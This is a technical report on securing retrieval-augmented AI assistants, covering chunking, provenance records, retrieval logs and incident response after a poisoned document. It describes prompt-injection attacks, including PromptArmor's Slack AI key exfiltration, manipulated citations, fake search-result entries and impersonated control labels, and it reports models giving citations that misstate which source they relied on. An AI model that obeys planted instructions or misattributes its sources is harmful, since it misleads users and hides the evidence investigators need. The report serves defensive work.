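In contextual retrieval, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, a language model reads the whole document and one chunk, then writes a short note on where the chunk fits in. The system places the note before the chunk and embeds the two together. Anthropic reported that with this method, the share of relevant passages missing from the top 20 results fell from 5.7% to 3.7%.

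Recent tests suggest that the benefit of contextual retrieval depends on the search method. Judging by Mangla's figures, it beat the plain heading path on Qasper by 3.4 points with a default mix of keyword and vector search, but by only about 0.1 points after a reranker re-scored the results. Caspari and colleagues also found that contextual retrieval rarely beat simpler methods, but they used 512-token chunks. Very short chunks are missing more context that an added note could restore.

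Lowering the chunk limit makes contextual retrieval much more expensive, because the model reads the whole document again for every chunk. At 4,000 tokens per chunk, the supplier manual needs 3 calls and about 48,000 input tokens. At 250 tokens, it needs 48 calls and about 588,000. (Some providers charge less for repeated text.)

The notes also give the attack a new route. *IntrAgent* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which contains the whole document and asks for a short description of one chunk. The model that writes the notes for the manual therefore receives the planted instruction 48 times. If it followed the instruction in one call out of ten, about five chunks would carry the attacker's recommendation, and most of those chunks would have been harmless before the notes were added. A screener that ran before this step would have approved all of them.

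A generated summary is as untrustworthy as the document behind it, even though the operator's own software wrote it. The operator should screen the summary and can also keep it from the model that answers the question. Mangla's tests did this by using summaries only for search and giving the answering model only the original text. This does not reduce search quality, but an attacker can still use the summary to raise a chunk's ranking.

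Mangla's method gives the indexing model only one chunk at a time, along with its heading path and a summary of the previous chunk. The model then writes a title, summary, keywords and sample questions. On Qasper, this performed about as well as contextual retrieval with roughly a sixth of the input. A planted instruction would appear directly in only one call, though it could still spread if the model copied it into the summary passed to the next call.

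### Late chunking

Late chunking embeds the whole document before dividing it, which adds context without adding words. Results so far are poor, although the idea is attractive for short chunks. On the million-document Wikipedia collection, Caspari and colleagues measured 89% recall with late chunking and 94% with ordinary chunks, using one embedding model. The other two models also did worse with late chunking. In Mangla's tests, late chunking lowered recall on Qasper by 11 points and made no detectable difference on FreshStack.

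Neither test used very short chunks, which could benefit most from late chunking. The earlier attack experiments did use them, and late chunking made one poisoning attack less successful at those lengths.

Late chunking changes the protection least of all these methods because it changes only the search. The screener, the reviewer and the answering model still receive the same short text. But a planted instruction's vector would reflect some of the honest text around it, so the instruction might match questions about spare parts without mentioning spare parts. An attacker might also influence the vectors of nearby honest chunks. The published tests do not measure either effect.

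### Where a strict limit hurts

For factual questions about ordinary prose, a limit of 250 to 500 tokens appears to reduce retrieval quality only slightly, provided that the splitter does not break up sentences and the operator keeps the total amount of retrieved text the same. Lower limits are harder to justify because chunks of 64 or 128 tokens still work for names and dates but fail on technical answers, even those only two or three sentences long.

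Contracts are difficult because a clause often depends on a definition many pages away. A longer chunk solves this only if it contains both. Contracts based on the same template are also easy to confuse, since a short clause may not show which agreement it belongs to. Mangla cites Reuter and colleagues (2025), who place a summary of the document before every chunk to reduce such mix-ups in legal collections. Adding the contract number and the parties' names from the operator's own records might do the same without generated text.

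Tables lose their meaning when the splitter separates the rows from the column headings. Suppose the supplier manual has a 1,000-token price table that starts with a 50-token row of headings. Cutting it into four 250-token chunks leaves three of them with numbers but no headings. Repeating the headings in each chunk fixes this within the 250-token limit, but the table then needs five chunks.

For source code, Chroma recommends keeping each function or class whole and splitting it by line only if it is too long. Half a function may lack the names of its inputs or the line that returns the result. Arbitrary cuts may also be a problem for clinical guidance. *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) cites a comparison by Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025) in which reviewers rated 50% of answers at least somewhat accurate with fixed-length chunks and 87% with chunks that adapted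 to the text. The two methods differed in more than chunk length, so a low limit alone may not cause a loss this large.

An operator can allow longer chunks for these materials and still screen them in short windows. The exception should depend on the document's source, not its format, because otherwise an attacker could get a longer chunk by putting the planted text in a table.

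## What source attribution means and what a chunk's record must hold

The system must record where each chunk came from before an operator can allow longer chunks from staff-approved documents, accept fewer chunks from outside email, or remove a harmful document. Engineers use "attribution" for three things, and only one of them reliably links a chunk to its document.

### Three meanings of attribution

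Each chunk is stored with a provenance record, which shows where its text came from. RAND's *Data Provenance* uses IBM's definition of provenance, a historical record of where data came from and how it changed, and notes that tracking typically begins at ingestion. A citation is a claim about what the answer relied on, shown to the user with the answer. Causal tracing estimates which retrieved text produced the answer, for example by removing one chunk at a time and asking the question again.

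Suppose a buyer asks the manufacturer's assistant which company should supply replacement pumps. The search returns two chunks of the buyer's own price comparison, one chunk of a delivery report and the chunk of the supplier manual that contains the planted instruction. The assistant recommends that supplier and cites the price comparison. The three kinds of attribution now give different results:

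- The provenance records list three documents, which are the price comparison, the delivery report and the manual.
- The citation names only the price comparison.
- Causal tracing points to the manual, because the recommendation changes only when the manual's chunk is missing.

An operator who trusted the citation would inspect the price comparison and find nothing wrong. The provenance records narrow the search to three documents but don't show which one caused the harm. Tracing can identify the chunk, but its result is an estimate, and the operator still needs the provenance record to find the other 47 chunks from the same manual.

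### The fields of a provenance record

In a white paper on securing its AI supply chain, Google describes provenance as a metadata document that records what went into an artifact and how it was made. A chunk's provenance therefore includes both the source document and the steps that turned it into chunks. The table shows an invented record for the 31st of the manual's 48 chunks.

| Field | Question it answers | Supplier manual, chunk 31 |
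|---|---|---|
| Document identifier | Which other chunks came from this document? | doc-7f3a91c2 |
| Version | Which revision contained this text? | 3 |
| Content hash | Is this still the text that the system indexed? | SHA-256, 9c41…e07b |
| Position | Where in the document is this text? | Characters 30,001 to 31,000 |
| Source system | By what route did the document arrive? | Supplier portal, manuals folder |
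| Submitted by | Who or what put it there? | External account supplier-0412 |
| Time of indexing | When could this text first have reached a user? | 14 September 2026, 02:10 UTC |
| Chunking settings | How can an engineer reproduce this chunk? | Extractor 5.1, recursive splitter, 250-token limit, no overlap |

The identifier should be a meaningless label that the ingestion software assigns once and never reuses. When the supplier revises the manual, the identifier stays the same and the version number goes up. If version 3 contains the planted instruction and version 2 does not, an investigator can check who submitted the change, and the operator may be able to restore version 2.

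A content hash is a short string computed from the text, and changing even one character produces a different string. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends storing a dataset's hash in a signed credential, so that anyone can check whether the data has changed. A matching hash does not mean the text is safe. The manual already contained the planted instruction when the software computed the first hash. A second hash, of the whole file, helps an operator find identical copies under other names, but it will not match a copy with even one added space.

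The position is in characters because models divide text into tokens differently. It refers to the extracted text, so the record also needs the extractor's version. If a new version started to keep page footers, every position after the first footer in the manual would shift. The record needs the splitter's settings for a similar reason. After a change to 1,000-token chunks, the manual has only 12 chunks, and a reference to chunk 31 in an old log can't be interpreted without the earlier settings.

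The software should identify the submitter from the login, never from the author field inside the file, because an attacker can write anything in that field. If a crawler collected the document, the record should include the crawling job and the address it visited. For a wiki page, the record should include the editor of each version, since the person who created the page may not have written the harmful paragraph.

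### File names, web addresses and mixed chunks

File names make poor identifiers because they are neither unique nor permanent. Three suppliers may each upload a file called "manual.pdf", and an operator who deletes a harmful one by name would also delete the two harmless ones. If a supplier renames its file, the software may index it as a new document and leave 48 chunks in the database under the old name.

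The page at a web address may have changed since the crawler visited, so the address does not reliably identify the text the crawler collected. File names and addresses are useful to people reading the record, but the software should not rely on them to decide what to delete.

A chunk must also never mix text from two documents. Suppose a splitter packs two 120-token emails into one 250-token chunk, and the record lists only the first. An operator who deletes the second email by its identifier leaves its text in the database. Deleting the whole chunk would also remove the first email. A user with permission to read only one of the emails could also receive both. The splitter should therefore start a new chunk with every document, even if this leaves some chunks very short.

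This rule cannot separate authors within one document. A reply that quotes an earlier email contains someone else's words, but its record lists only the reply as the source. Summaries that a language model generates from several documents are easier to handle, because the software can track which documents went into the model's input and list them all in the summary's record.

### The retrieval log

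A provenance record describes where a chunk came from but not which answers it influenced. The operator needs the retrieval log to trace those answers. For each answer, a useful log records the time, the question, the identifier and version of every chunk in the prompt, the model version, the answer itself and any citations.

The software that assembles the prompt should write the log, because it has the exact text sent to the model. A log of search results alone could include chunks that the reranker discarded and omit text that the system added later, such as the rest of a parent passage.

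Citations cannot replace this log, because they cover only a fraction of what the search returns. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) analysed conversations donated by users of four chatbots. The share of returned web pages that the chatbots cited ranged from 1.8% for Grok to 34.1% for DeepSeek, with ChatGPT at 13.3%.

Many of the uncited pages were probably irrelevant, but not all. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims in the answers were supported only by retrieved pages that the answer never cited. A page can support a claim without being its source, so these figures don't directly count missing sources. They do show that an investigator who reads only the cited pages may miss much of the relevant material.

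The log takes little storage. A system that answers 1,000 questions a day, using twenty chunks for each, adds only 20,000 identifiers a day. The users' questions are the sensitive part of the log, so the operator has to restrict access to it and decide how long to keep it.

### What Slack AI cited

An accurate citation can still mislead an investigation, as a case from August 2024 shows. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack on an assistant that answered questions from messages in a company's Slack workspace. The assistant searched the user's private channels and all public channels, including those the user had never joined.

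In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user kept an API key, a password for software, in a private Slack channel. The attacker could not read that channel, but created a public one with no other members. The attacker posted an instruction there to answer questions about the key with a false error message and a link to log in again, with the key hidden in the link's address. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, the assistant received both the user's stored message and the attacker's instruction, and displayed the link. Clicking it would have sent the key to the attacker.

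The answer cited only the user's private channel. This was correct, since the key came from there, but it omitted the attacker's message, which had made the key part of a trap. That message was also missing from the first page of search results, so the user had little chance of noticing it.

PromptArmor's second demonstration used a similar message to place a phishing link in a summary of a manager's messages. This time, the citation named the attacker's channel. PromptArmor called the citation behaviour "fairly stochastic", though two demonstrations are too few to show how often Slack AI left out the harmful source.

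Slack at first judged the evidence insufficient. Its staff worked out what had happened from a citation in one of PromptArmor's videos, and replied that it referred to a public channel, which every member of a workspace can search by design. PromptArmor then published its report, and Slack announced a patch a day later, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. In both demonstrations, a retrieval log would have listed the attacker's message, whether or not the answer cited it.

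### How often citations are wrong

Citations are often wrong even when nobody is attacking the system. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search products, measured citation accuracy of 40% to 68% for ordinary AI search engines and 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives results from two other benchmarks. On one, accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On the other, whose tasks came from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks differ in tasks and scoring, so the figures do not show whether citations are improving.

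Accuracy of this kind means that the cited page supports the sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from faithfulness, which requires that the model actually relied on the page. A model can write an answer first and then attach whatever source seems to fit. In the pump example, the price comparison might well support what the answer says about prices, and a perfect accuracy score would not show that the recommendation came from the manual.

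Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested faithfulness with a small open model, which answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. They copied four words of an answer into a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and had cited an article about him. After they added the four words to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

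The citation moved to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 sentences (13%) on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but for 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two had similar rates, and the third did slightly worse.

Wallat and colleagues reported a much higher figure, with up to 57% of citations unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan caution that such rates can mislead without a control. In one version of their test, they added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. That rate looks high, but it was 100% without the added words, because they had selected only passages that the model was already citing. The 57% may therefore overstate the problem.

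An attacker could exploit this weakness by planting the instruction in one document and the wording of the expected answer in another, so that the citation leads investigators to the second. Khan and Bhuyan did not test such an attack, and larger models may be harder to fool. A simpler method is to tell the model which source to cite. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists manipulated citations as a separate technique, according to PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes the catalogue's data. The entry's example is an August 2024 exercise in which researchers from the security company Zenity manipulated Microsoft 365 Copilot by email, the route EchoLeak later used.

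After an attack, a citation can suggest where to look first, but it isn't enough evidence to clear or delete a document.

### Text that imitates a separate document

An attacker can also mislead the model about a chunk's origin without changing the real record. MITRE D3FEND calls this technique *False RAG Entry Injection* (AML.T0071). The attacker adds text to an ordinary document so that the text looks to the model like a separate search result, and may give it a false title, author and creation date.

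In the supplier manual, the planted text might finish a paragraph about torque settings and then imitate the start of a new result, such as a pump comparison by the manufacturer's own purchasing department. The assistant could then recommend the supplier and cite this comparison, which would reassure the buyer.

The false heading names a document that does not exist, so an operator who searches the database for it finds nothing to delete. MITRE D3FEND notes that the technique also bypasses tools that monitor the data. The real provenance record still correctly identifies the text as chunk 31 of the manual. A low chunk size limit offers little protection, since a false heading adds only a few tokens to the instruction.

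PromptRiskDB lists no mitigation for this technique, but an operator can limit the damage by keeping the real identifiers and the retrieval log outside the text the model reads. The software can give each passage a random tag valid for only one question. The model cites the tag, and the software looks it up in the log to display the document's real title. An invented comparison has no valid tag, so a citation to it fails the lookup and the software can flag the answer. Numbering the passages from 1 to 20 is weaker, because an attacker can guess a number that will be in use.

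Random tags ensure only that every source shown to the user is a real document that was in the prompt. The model can still follow the planted instruction or cite the wrong passage.

Digital signatures protect the records from someone who gains access to the database. The ingestion software signs each record, including the hash of the chunk's text, with a secret key, so other software can detect any later change to the record or the text. The key has to be stored outside the database, or the intruder could use it to sign false records. The log needs similar protection, since an intruder who could edit it could remove the harmful chunk from the history.

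A valid signature shows that the ingestion software created the record, not that the document is trustworthy. If the supplier uploads the manual through the portal as usual, all 48 chunks receive valid signatures, including the one with the planted instruction. The operator also needs a way to revoke a signed record after discovering that its document is harmful.

### Showing source labels to the model

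An operator with reliable records could also show them to the model, hoping it would give less weight to a chunk labelled as coming from an outside supplier. Models respond to such labels, but this can help an attacker as much as a defender.

In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) measured how authorship labels affect a model's citations. For each question, they gave Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 a set of retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer. They labelled each document as written by a human or a language model, and sometimes swapped the labels. They measured precision (the share of citations that named the right document) and recall (how often the model cited the right document).

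The paper reports that authorship information changed attribution quality by 3% to 18%. In its detailed results, these figures are percentage-point gaps between two opposite ways of labelling the documents. All three models cited more accurately when the right document was labelled as human-written and the others as model-written. GPT-4 was the least sensitive, with gaps of 3 to 11 points.

The labels had this effect even when they were false. In one test, humans had written every document. Llama 3's precision was 57% when the right document had the human label and 46% when it had the model label. The share of correct answers barely changed (81% and 78%), so the labels mainly affected which document the model cited. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently.

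Labels can also affect which of two conflicting statements a model accepts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of equally plausible statements about fictional people, places and organisations, and attributed them to invented sources. All 13 models favoured a statement with a source over one without. Eleven preferred statements from both government agencies and newspapers to those from private individuals and social media users. The invented sources had no record of accuracy, so the models were responding to the type of source.

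An attacker can exploit this preference by faking authority, and adding the name of an invented government testing institute to the supplier manual takes only a few words. Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the models' preference, so even genuine labels may not protect against an attacker who plants the same falsehood many times.

Zhu (2026), in *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, tested text in retrieved documents that imitated a system's own labels. This text made several recent models more likely to reveal information that their instructions told them to withhold, but it barely affected GPT-5.5. The prompt change that helped most consistently was telling the model explicitly that labels inside documents are only data and keeping them apart from the system's own labels, but this failed with some models. A general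 warning was unreliable and made one model more likely to reveal the information.

Genuine labels can also mislead, because a source may be trustworthy on one subject and not on another. The supplier can be trusted on its pumps' torque settings but not on whether to buy the pumps. Labelling the manual as an official document would be accurate, but it would also make the planted recommendation seem more credible.

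Using the records in software that acts before the model reads anything is safer. For example, the search could exclude documents from suppliers when a buyer asks which supplier to choose. The interface can also show users which documents were in the prompt and who submitted them. A buyer who sees that one of these documents came from the recommended supplier has good reason to check the recommendation.

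## How document identifiers are used after an incident

Suppose that on 5 October a buyer at the manufacturer complains about the assistant, which told her, without a convincing reason, to order replacement pumps from a supplier that charges a third more than its competitors. The system indexed the planted instruction on 14 September, so the instruction has had 21 days to affect other people's answers. The assistant answers 1,000 questions a day. The operator keeps provenance records and a retrieval log.

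### From one complaint to every affected answer

The investigators first trace the buyer's answer to its source. They look it up in the log and find that the prompt contained four chunks. Reading these takes a few minutes, and they find that chunk 31 of the supplier manual contains an instruction to recommend the supplier. From the chunk's record they get the document, the account that submitted it and the route by which it arrived. They then check what else the document or the account may have affected. All the counts in this table are invented.

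| What the investigators ask | Where they look | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which chunks were in the prompt for the buyer's answer? | Retrieval log | 4 chunks from 3 documents |
| Where did the suspicious chunk come from? | Its provenance record | Supplier manual, version 3, uploaded by supplier-0412 through the supplier portal |
| Which other chunks came from that version? | All provenance records | 47 chunks |
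| What else did the account upload? | All provenance records | 5 documents, 110 chunks |
| Which answers since 14 September had chunk 31 in the prompt? | Retrieval log | 36 answers |
| Which other answers used the rest of the manual? | Retrieval log | 240 answers |
| Which other answers used the account's other documents? | Retrieval log | 310 answers |

That leaves 586 answers to check out of 21,000. At two minutes each, the team needs about 20 hours instead of 700, and it can start with the 36 answers whose prompts contained the planted instruction. Suppose 14 of those recommend the supplier, while the other 22 are about torque settings or delivery times and look harmless. The team now knows which 14 answers to correct and who received them. But the identifiers did not prevent those answers, and the investigation began only because one buyer became suspicious and complained.

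Some affected answers may not be among the 586. If the assistant keeps earlier turns of a conversation in its prompt, a bad recommendation can influence the next answer even when the search returns nothing from the manual. The log also needs a conversation identifier so the team can read what followed each of the 36 answers.

Version numbers also reduce how much investigators have to read, because they can compare versions 2 and 3 and look only at what changed. They should compare the extracted text rather than the chunk hashes. If the splitter cuts at fixed intervals, inserting 40 tokens shifts every later chunk boundary, so chunks 31 to 48 would all have new hashes even though only one of them contains new text.

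The name supplier-0412 identifies a login but not the person who used it. Somebody may have stolen the supplier's password, in which case the supplier's older documents may be good. That is a reason to check the account's other five documents before deleting them.

Without document identifiers, the team could still search the database for the wording of the planted instruction, but this could miss a reworded copy in another of the account's files. The team could not list the affected answers without the retrieval log. It could ask old questions again, but the collection may have changed since September.

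### Blocking first, deleting later

The quickest response is to block the manual at search time by adding a rule that makes the search software skip every chunk with the identifier doc-7f3a91c2. The rule works from the next question onwards, and the team can lift it if the manual turns out to be harmless. The software has to apply the rule before it picks the top-k chunks, because otherwise the blocked chunks would take up places and users would get fewer usable ones. The rule also has to cover parent passages, which some systems fetch from a separate store.

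The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends quarantining the data source when an attack affects a RAG system. It also advises making forensic copies, including one of the vector database, before containment. Taken literally, this would leave the assistant giving bad advice while the team makes the copies. A search-time block doesn't change the stored text, so the team can apply it immediately and copy the evidence afterwards.

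To remove the document, the team must delete its 48 chunks and their vectors. They must also take the file out of the portal's folder, or the next ingestion run may index it again. They should keep the provenance record but mark it as revoked, so that the ingestion software can reject the same file and old log entries still make sense.

The operator may prefer to delete chunk 31 and keep the other 47. This is safe only if the investigators have checked all the changes in version 3. Even then, with late chunking, the vectors of the neighbouring chunks could reflect the planted instruction, so the software would have to embed the cleaned manual again. Restoring version 2 is simpler, if the attacker did not tamper with it too.

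### What survives deletion

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) measured how long deleted text kept appearing in Microsoft 365 Copilot's answers. The researchers put a false sales report in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, then deleted it and repeated a question until the answer changed. Copilot searched an index that it refreshed periodically, so the deletion didn't affect its answers immediately.

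| What the researchers deleted | Time until the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The whole false document | 42 seconds |
| Only the false text within the document | 74 seconds |
| A whole genuine document | 164 seconds |
| Only the relevant text within a genuine document | 183 seconds |

A three-minute delay hardly matters after three weeks of bad answers, but these figures describe one product in 2024. The delay depends on how often a system updates its index, so an operator who re-indexes every night could serve a deleted manual for most of a day. Blocking the document at search time avoids this, because the block works even while the old chunks are still in the index.

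The dead links are more worrying. Copilot still cited the deleted report, but the link led to an error page, so the reader could not find out who had written it. An attacker could plant a document, wait for a few answers to use it and then delete it. If the operator's software deletes the provenance record along with the document, the attacker has destroyed the evidence too.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues also describe how false information can outlive its source when an employee saves Copilot's answer in a new document, which Copilot may later retrieve for someone else. In the pump incident, the team would have to look for such leftovers in several places:

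- Cached answers. Many systems store answers to common questions and reuse them. The team can clear the right ones only if each cached answer is stored with the identifiers of the chunks behind it.
- Generated summaries. The software can delete or regenerate any summary whose record lists the manual as a source.
- Copies. If a buyer pasted the recommendation into a purchasing memo, the memo has its own identifier and an honest author. Nothing in its record leads back to the manual, so the team has to search for text that resembles the 14 bad answers.
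- Agent memory. An assistant that keeps notes between conversations may have recorded the supplier as the preferred one.

Agent memory is the easiest of these to forget. Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems*, a summary of the same framework, lists memory changes among the events to record. In one of the framework's sample playbooks, the team isolates the suspicious memory, deletes or relabels the harmful entries, and resets the agent if those entries have affected its planning. A reset would also erase useful notes. If each note were stored with the identifiers of the chunks in the prompt when the agent wrote it, the team could remove only the notes that followed from chunk 31.

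Restoring a backup can bring back revoked documents, so the operator needs to reapply the list of revoked identifiers before anyone uses the system.

### RAGtrap and revocation by source

*RAGtrap*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kapelinski and Kreutz, describes a prototype for this kind of recovery. A program between the document loader and the database makes a signed provenance record for every chunk. The record includes the chunk's address, a hash of its exact text, and the party that supplied it, which the paper calls the source identity. To speed up an investigation, one lookup table maps the hash of a suspicious text to its source, and another maps a source to all its chunks. When an operator revokes a source, the software deletes everything the source supplied and refuses anything new from it.

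In their first experiment, Kapelinski and Kreutz tested the lookup from text to source on 100 questions from Natural Questions, with ten retrieved passages each. Half of the 1,000 passages came from the PoisonedRAG attack. The lookup identified the source of 495 of the 500 poisoned passages. The other five were identical to passages recorded under a harmless source. RAGtrap gives no result in such cases, because the text alone can't show which source is responsible.

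A RAGtrap lookup took 0.08 milliseconds and required no calls to a language model. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, which judge passages from their text, took 1.7 seconds and 65 milliseconds per passage, respectively. Kapelinski and Kreutz acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair because the methods do different jobs. RAGtrap can trace chunk 31 to supplier-0412, but it can't determine whether the chunk is harmful, so someone has to establish that first.

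The lookup also fails if the investigator's copy differs from the stored text by even one character. When the researchers altered 30% of the poisoned passages at random, the share traced fell to 69%, and when they altered half, it fell to 50%. Both figures are close to the share of passages left unaltered, since every altered passage fails. Logging chunk identifiers avoids this problem because investigators can read the stored chunk instead of copying suspicious text from a screen or fetching the web page again.

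In the second experiment, 206 documents each contained three poisoned chunks alongside clean ones. Deleting every affected document removed 1,290 chunks, of which 672 (52%) were clean. Revoking the attacker's source removed the 618 poisoned chunks and no clean ones. When each document contained only one poisoned chunk, 77% of the chunks removed by deleting whole documents were clean.

Revocation scored perfectly because Kapelinski and Kreutz gave all the poisoned passages one source identity and the clean passages others, so it could not have removed a clean one. The more useful finding is how much good text an operator loses by deleting whole documents that several people have written, such as wiki pages.

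Real sources seldom separate honest documents from malicious ones so neatly. Revoking supplier-0412 would delete the manual's 48 chunks and 110 chunks from the supplier's other documents, most of them probably honest. If all suppliers shared one portal account, revoking it would delete every supplier's manuals. An operator can therefore revoke a source only as precisely as the ingestion software identified it.

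In the paper's speed measurements, finding and deleting 100 chunks among 4.4 million took 43 microseconds with the lookup table and 208 milliseconds by searching the whole collection. The lookup table was 4,847 times faster, but a team investigating a three-week-old attack will not notice a saving of a fifth of a second. The prototype also kept everything in memory, so the times exclude database access, network delays and clearing caches.

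Signing adds modest overhead. It takes about 56 microseconds per chunk, and each record takes up 575 bytes, or 575 MB for a million chunks. A lower chunk size limit increases this overhead because it creates more chunks. The supplier manual, which has 48 KB of text, needs 48 records totalling about 28 KB if its chunks are 250 tokens long, but under 2 KB of records if they are 4,000 tokens long.

A third experiment checked whether the poisoned passages affected answers. Given the top five passages for each question, a small Qwen model gave the attacker's answer to 98 of the 100 questions.

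RAGtrap is designed for sources that may be dishonest, but it relies on an honest operator. Its threat model excludes employees who can change stored text and sign a new record, and attackers who have copied the signing key.

### RAGShield and the trusted insider

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, uses provenance earlier, to keep bad documents out. The design is for government services that answer questions about taxes and benefits. (The details here are from the first version, of 1 April 2026. Kapelinski and Kreutz note that a later version addresses a different problem.)

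The first of RAGShield's five layers accepts only documents with a valid signature, and blocks a document if more than 20% of its content is hidden from human readers. The second multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a trust score, which ranges from 1.0 for laws and official regulations to 0.1 for unsigned material. A public comment with a similarity of 0.9 and a trust score of 0.3 scores 0.27, so it ranks below an agency publication with a similarity of 0.6 and a trust score of 0.8, which scores 0.48.

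The third layer compares each new document with the existing collection. It flags a document if it is similar but not nearly identical to an authoritative one, has too few documents on the same subject to support it, or is unusually far from the average for its topic. The fourth layer shows the trust information to the model and adds it to citations. The fifth determines whether the system answers normally, answers with a warning flag or refuses, and keeps an audit trail.

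Patil tested this on 500 passages from Natural Questions, with 63 planted documents and 200 questions. The table shows the attack success rate for five kinds of attacker. The two defences used for comparison are RobustRAG, which handles each retrieved passage separately and takes a majority vote, and RAGDefender, which discards retrieved passages that look like outliers.

| Attacker | No defence | RAGShield, first layer only | RAGShield | RobustRAG | RAGDefender |
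|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, no signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| Outsider, forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Insider, valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Hidden text in a signed file | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.5% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% | 11.0% |

Signatures stopped the outsiders but had no effect on insiders, who have valid keys. The complete system scored 0%, but when Patil tested the third layer alone, it also scored 0% against all five attackers. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that signatures add anything to the content checks. RobustRAG did almost as well without any provenance.

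The attacks were also weak. At most 13% succeeded against an undefended system, compared with about 90% for PoisonedRAG in its own tests. Patil wrote simplified versions of both rival defences and used a simpler substitute for the digital signatures. Ten separate examples showed how false documents would lead to wrong answers about taxes and benefits, but these were not tested on a deployed model.

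The content checks need a clean collection to compare against. When Patil poisoned the collection before switching RAGShield on, attacks still failed with 2% of the collection poisoned, but 5.7% succeeded with 5% poisoned and 12.9% with 10%. A legitimate update might also cause a false alarm, since a new edition of a tax guide, for example, is similar to the old one but not identical. Patil reports no false positives, but tested for them with ordinary questions, not legitimate updates.

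In a sixth test, an insider changed single numbers in 20 documents already in the collection, such as 1788 to 1789, and the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time. The third layer checks only new documents, and the edited documents kept their good reputation. The embeddings of the edited passages were also almost identical to those of the originals, with an average similarity of 0.9964.

The supplier manual is a similar case. Buyers had relied on versions 1 and 2, and version 3 arrived from the same account by the usual route. Patil proposes storing a hash of every approved document and requiring fresh approval for any change. This would have held version 3 until somebody reviewed it. It would also hold every honest update, so the operator would have to pay for those reviews, and a reviewer who isn't looking for an attack may approve the planted sentence.

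Patil also gives two formulas that flatter the defence. One sets an upper limit on attack success by multiplying the undefended rate by the share of unsigned documents. That assumes the danger is proportional to the number of unsigned documents, but PoisonedRAG needed only five texts among millions. The other is for insiders. If the system blocks a share *D* of attacks and investigators identify the insider behind a share *F* of the rest, the formula gives the effective defence as

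*D* + (1 − *D*) × *F*.

A success rate that counts both blocked and traced attacks would be 100% even if every attack reached a user, as long as investigators always identified the attacker. Tracing attackers afterwards is valuable, but it should be reported separately from prevention.

For government buyers, Patil maps RAGShield to 15 controls in SP 800-53, the security control catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency. Patil matches hash checks to the control on information integrity (SI-7), the audit trail to event logging (AU-2), and a blocked answer to incident handling (IR-4). The main control, supply chain protection, is listed as SA-12, although Revision 5 moved it to a separate family, SR. The mapping can help an agency with its paperwork, but it is the designer's own reading of the controls, not an audit.

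Processing time is short, at an estimated 6 milliseconds per document and 10 per question. The larger obstacle is that most government documents have no signatures. For these, Patil suggests accepting weaker evidence, such as a verified web address, but setting a lower maximum trust score.

### What official and industry guidance asks operators to log

The Coalition for Secure AI framework has the most specific list of what to record. Its twelve items include the time, the user, the full prompt and answer, the model version, any tools the model used, a session identifier and the documents retrieved. The framework recommends keeping the raw answer because the same input may not produce the same answer again.

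The framework's "documents retrieved" field is ambiguous. A log that listed only document names would have identified the manual, but not version 3 or chunk 31, and the investigators would have had to treat 276 answers as equally suspicious instead of 36. Operators who follow the framework should therefore record chunk identifiers and versions in that field.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), a joint information sheet with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, focuses on where the data used to train and operate AI systems in general comes from. The agencies advise operators to track the data's origin, log its path through the system, and keep this history in a signed database that allows additions but no changes. Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. For the manual, this would reliably record that supplier-0412 submitted version 3, but a signature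 from a stolen account would look just as valid.

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is a more general introduction for security staff who don't know much about AI. It includes EchoLeak as an example and gives criteria for telling AI incidents from ordinary security incidents. OWASP's earlier entry on vector and embedding weaknesses discusses retrieval logs more directly. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also lists retrieved sources among the logs that should be available after an incident, because it can be hard to prove what happened without them.

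### How much to keep, and for how long

A log can contain the full text of every retrieved chunk or only the identifiers. If each answer uses twenty chunks of 250 tokens, the full text comes to about 20 KB per answer, or roughly 7 GB a year at 1,000 answers a day, which is affordable to store. The bigger problem is that the log becomes a second copy of the documents people ask about most, including contracts and personnel files, all readable by anyone with access to the log.

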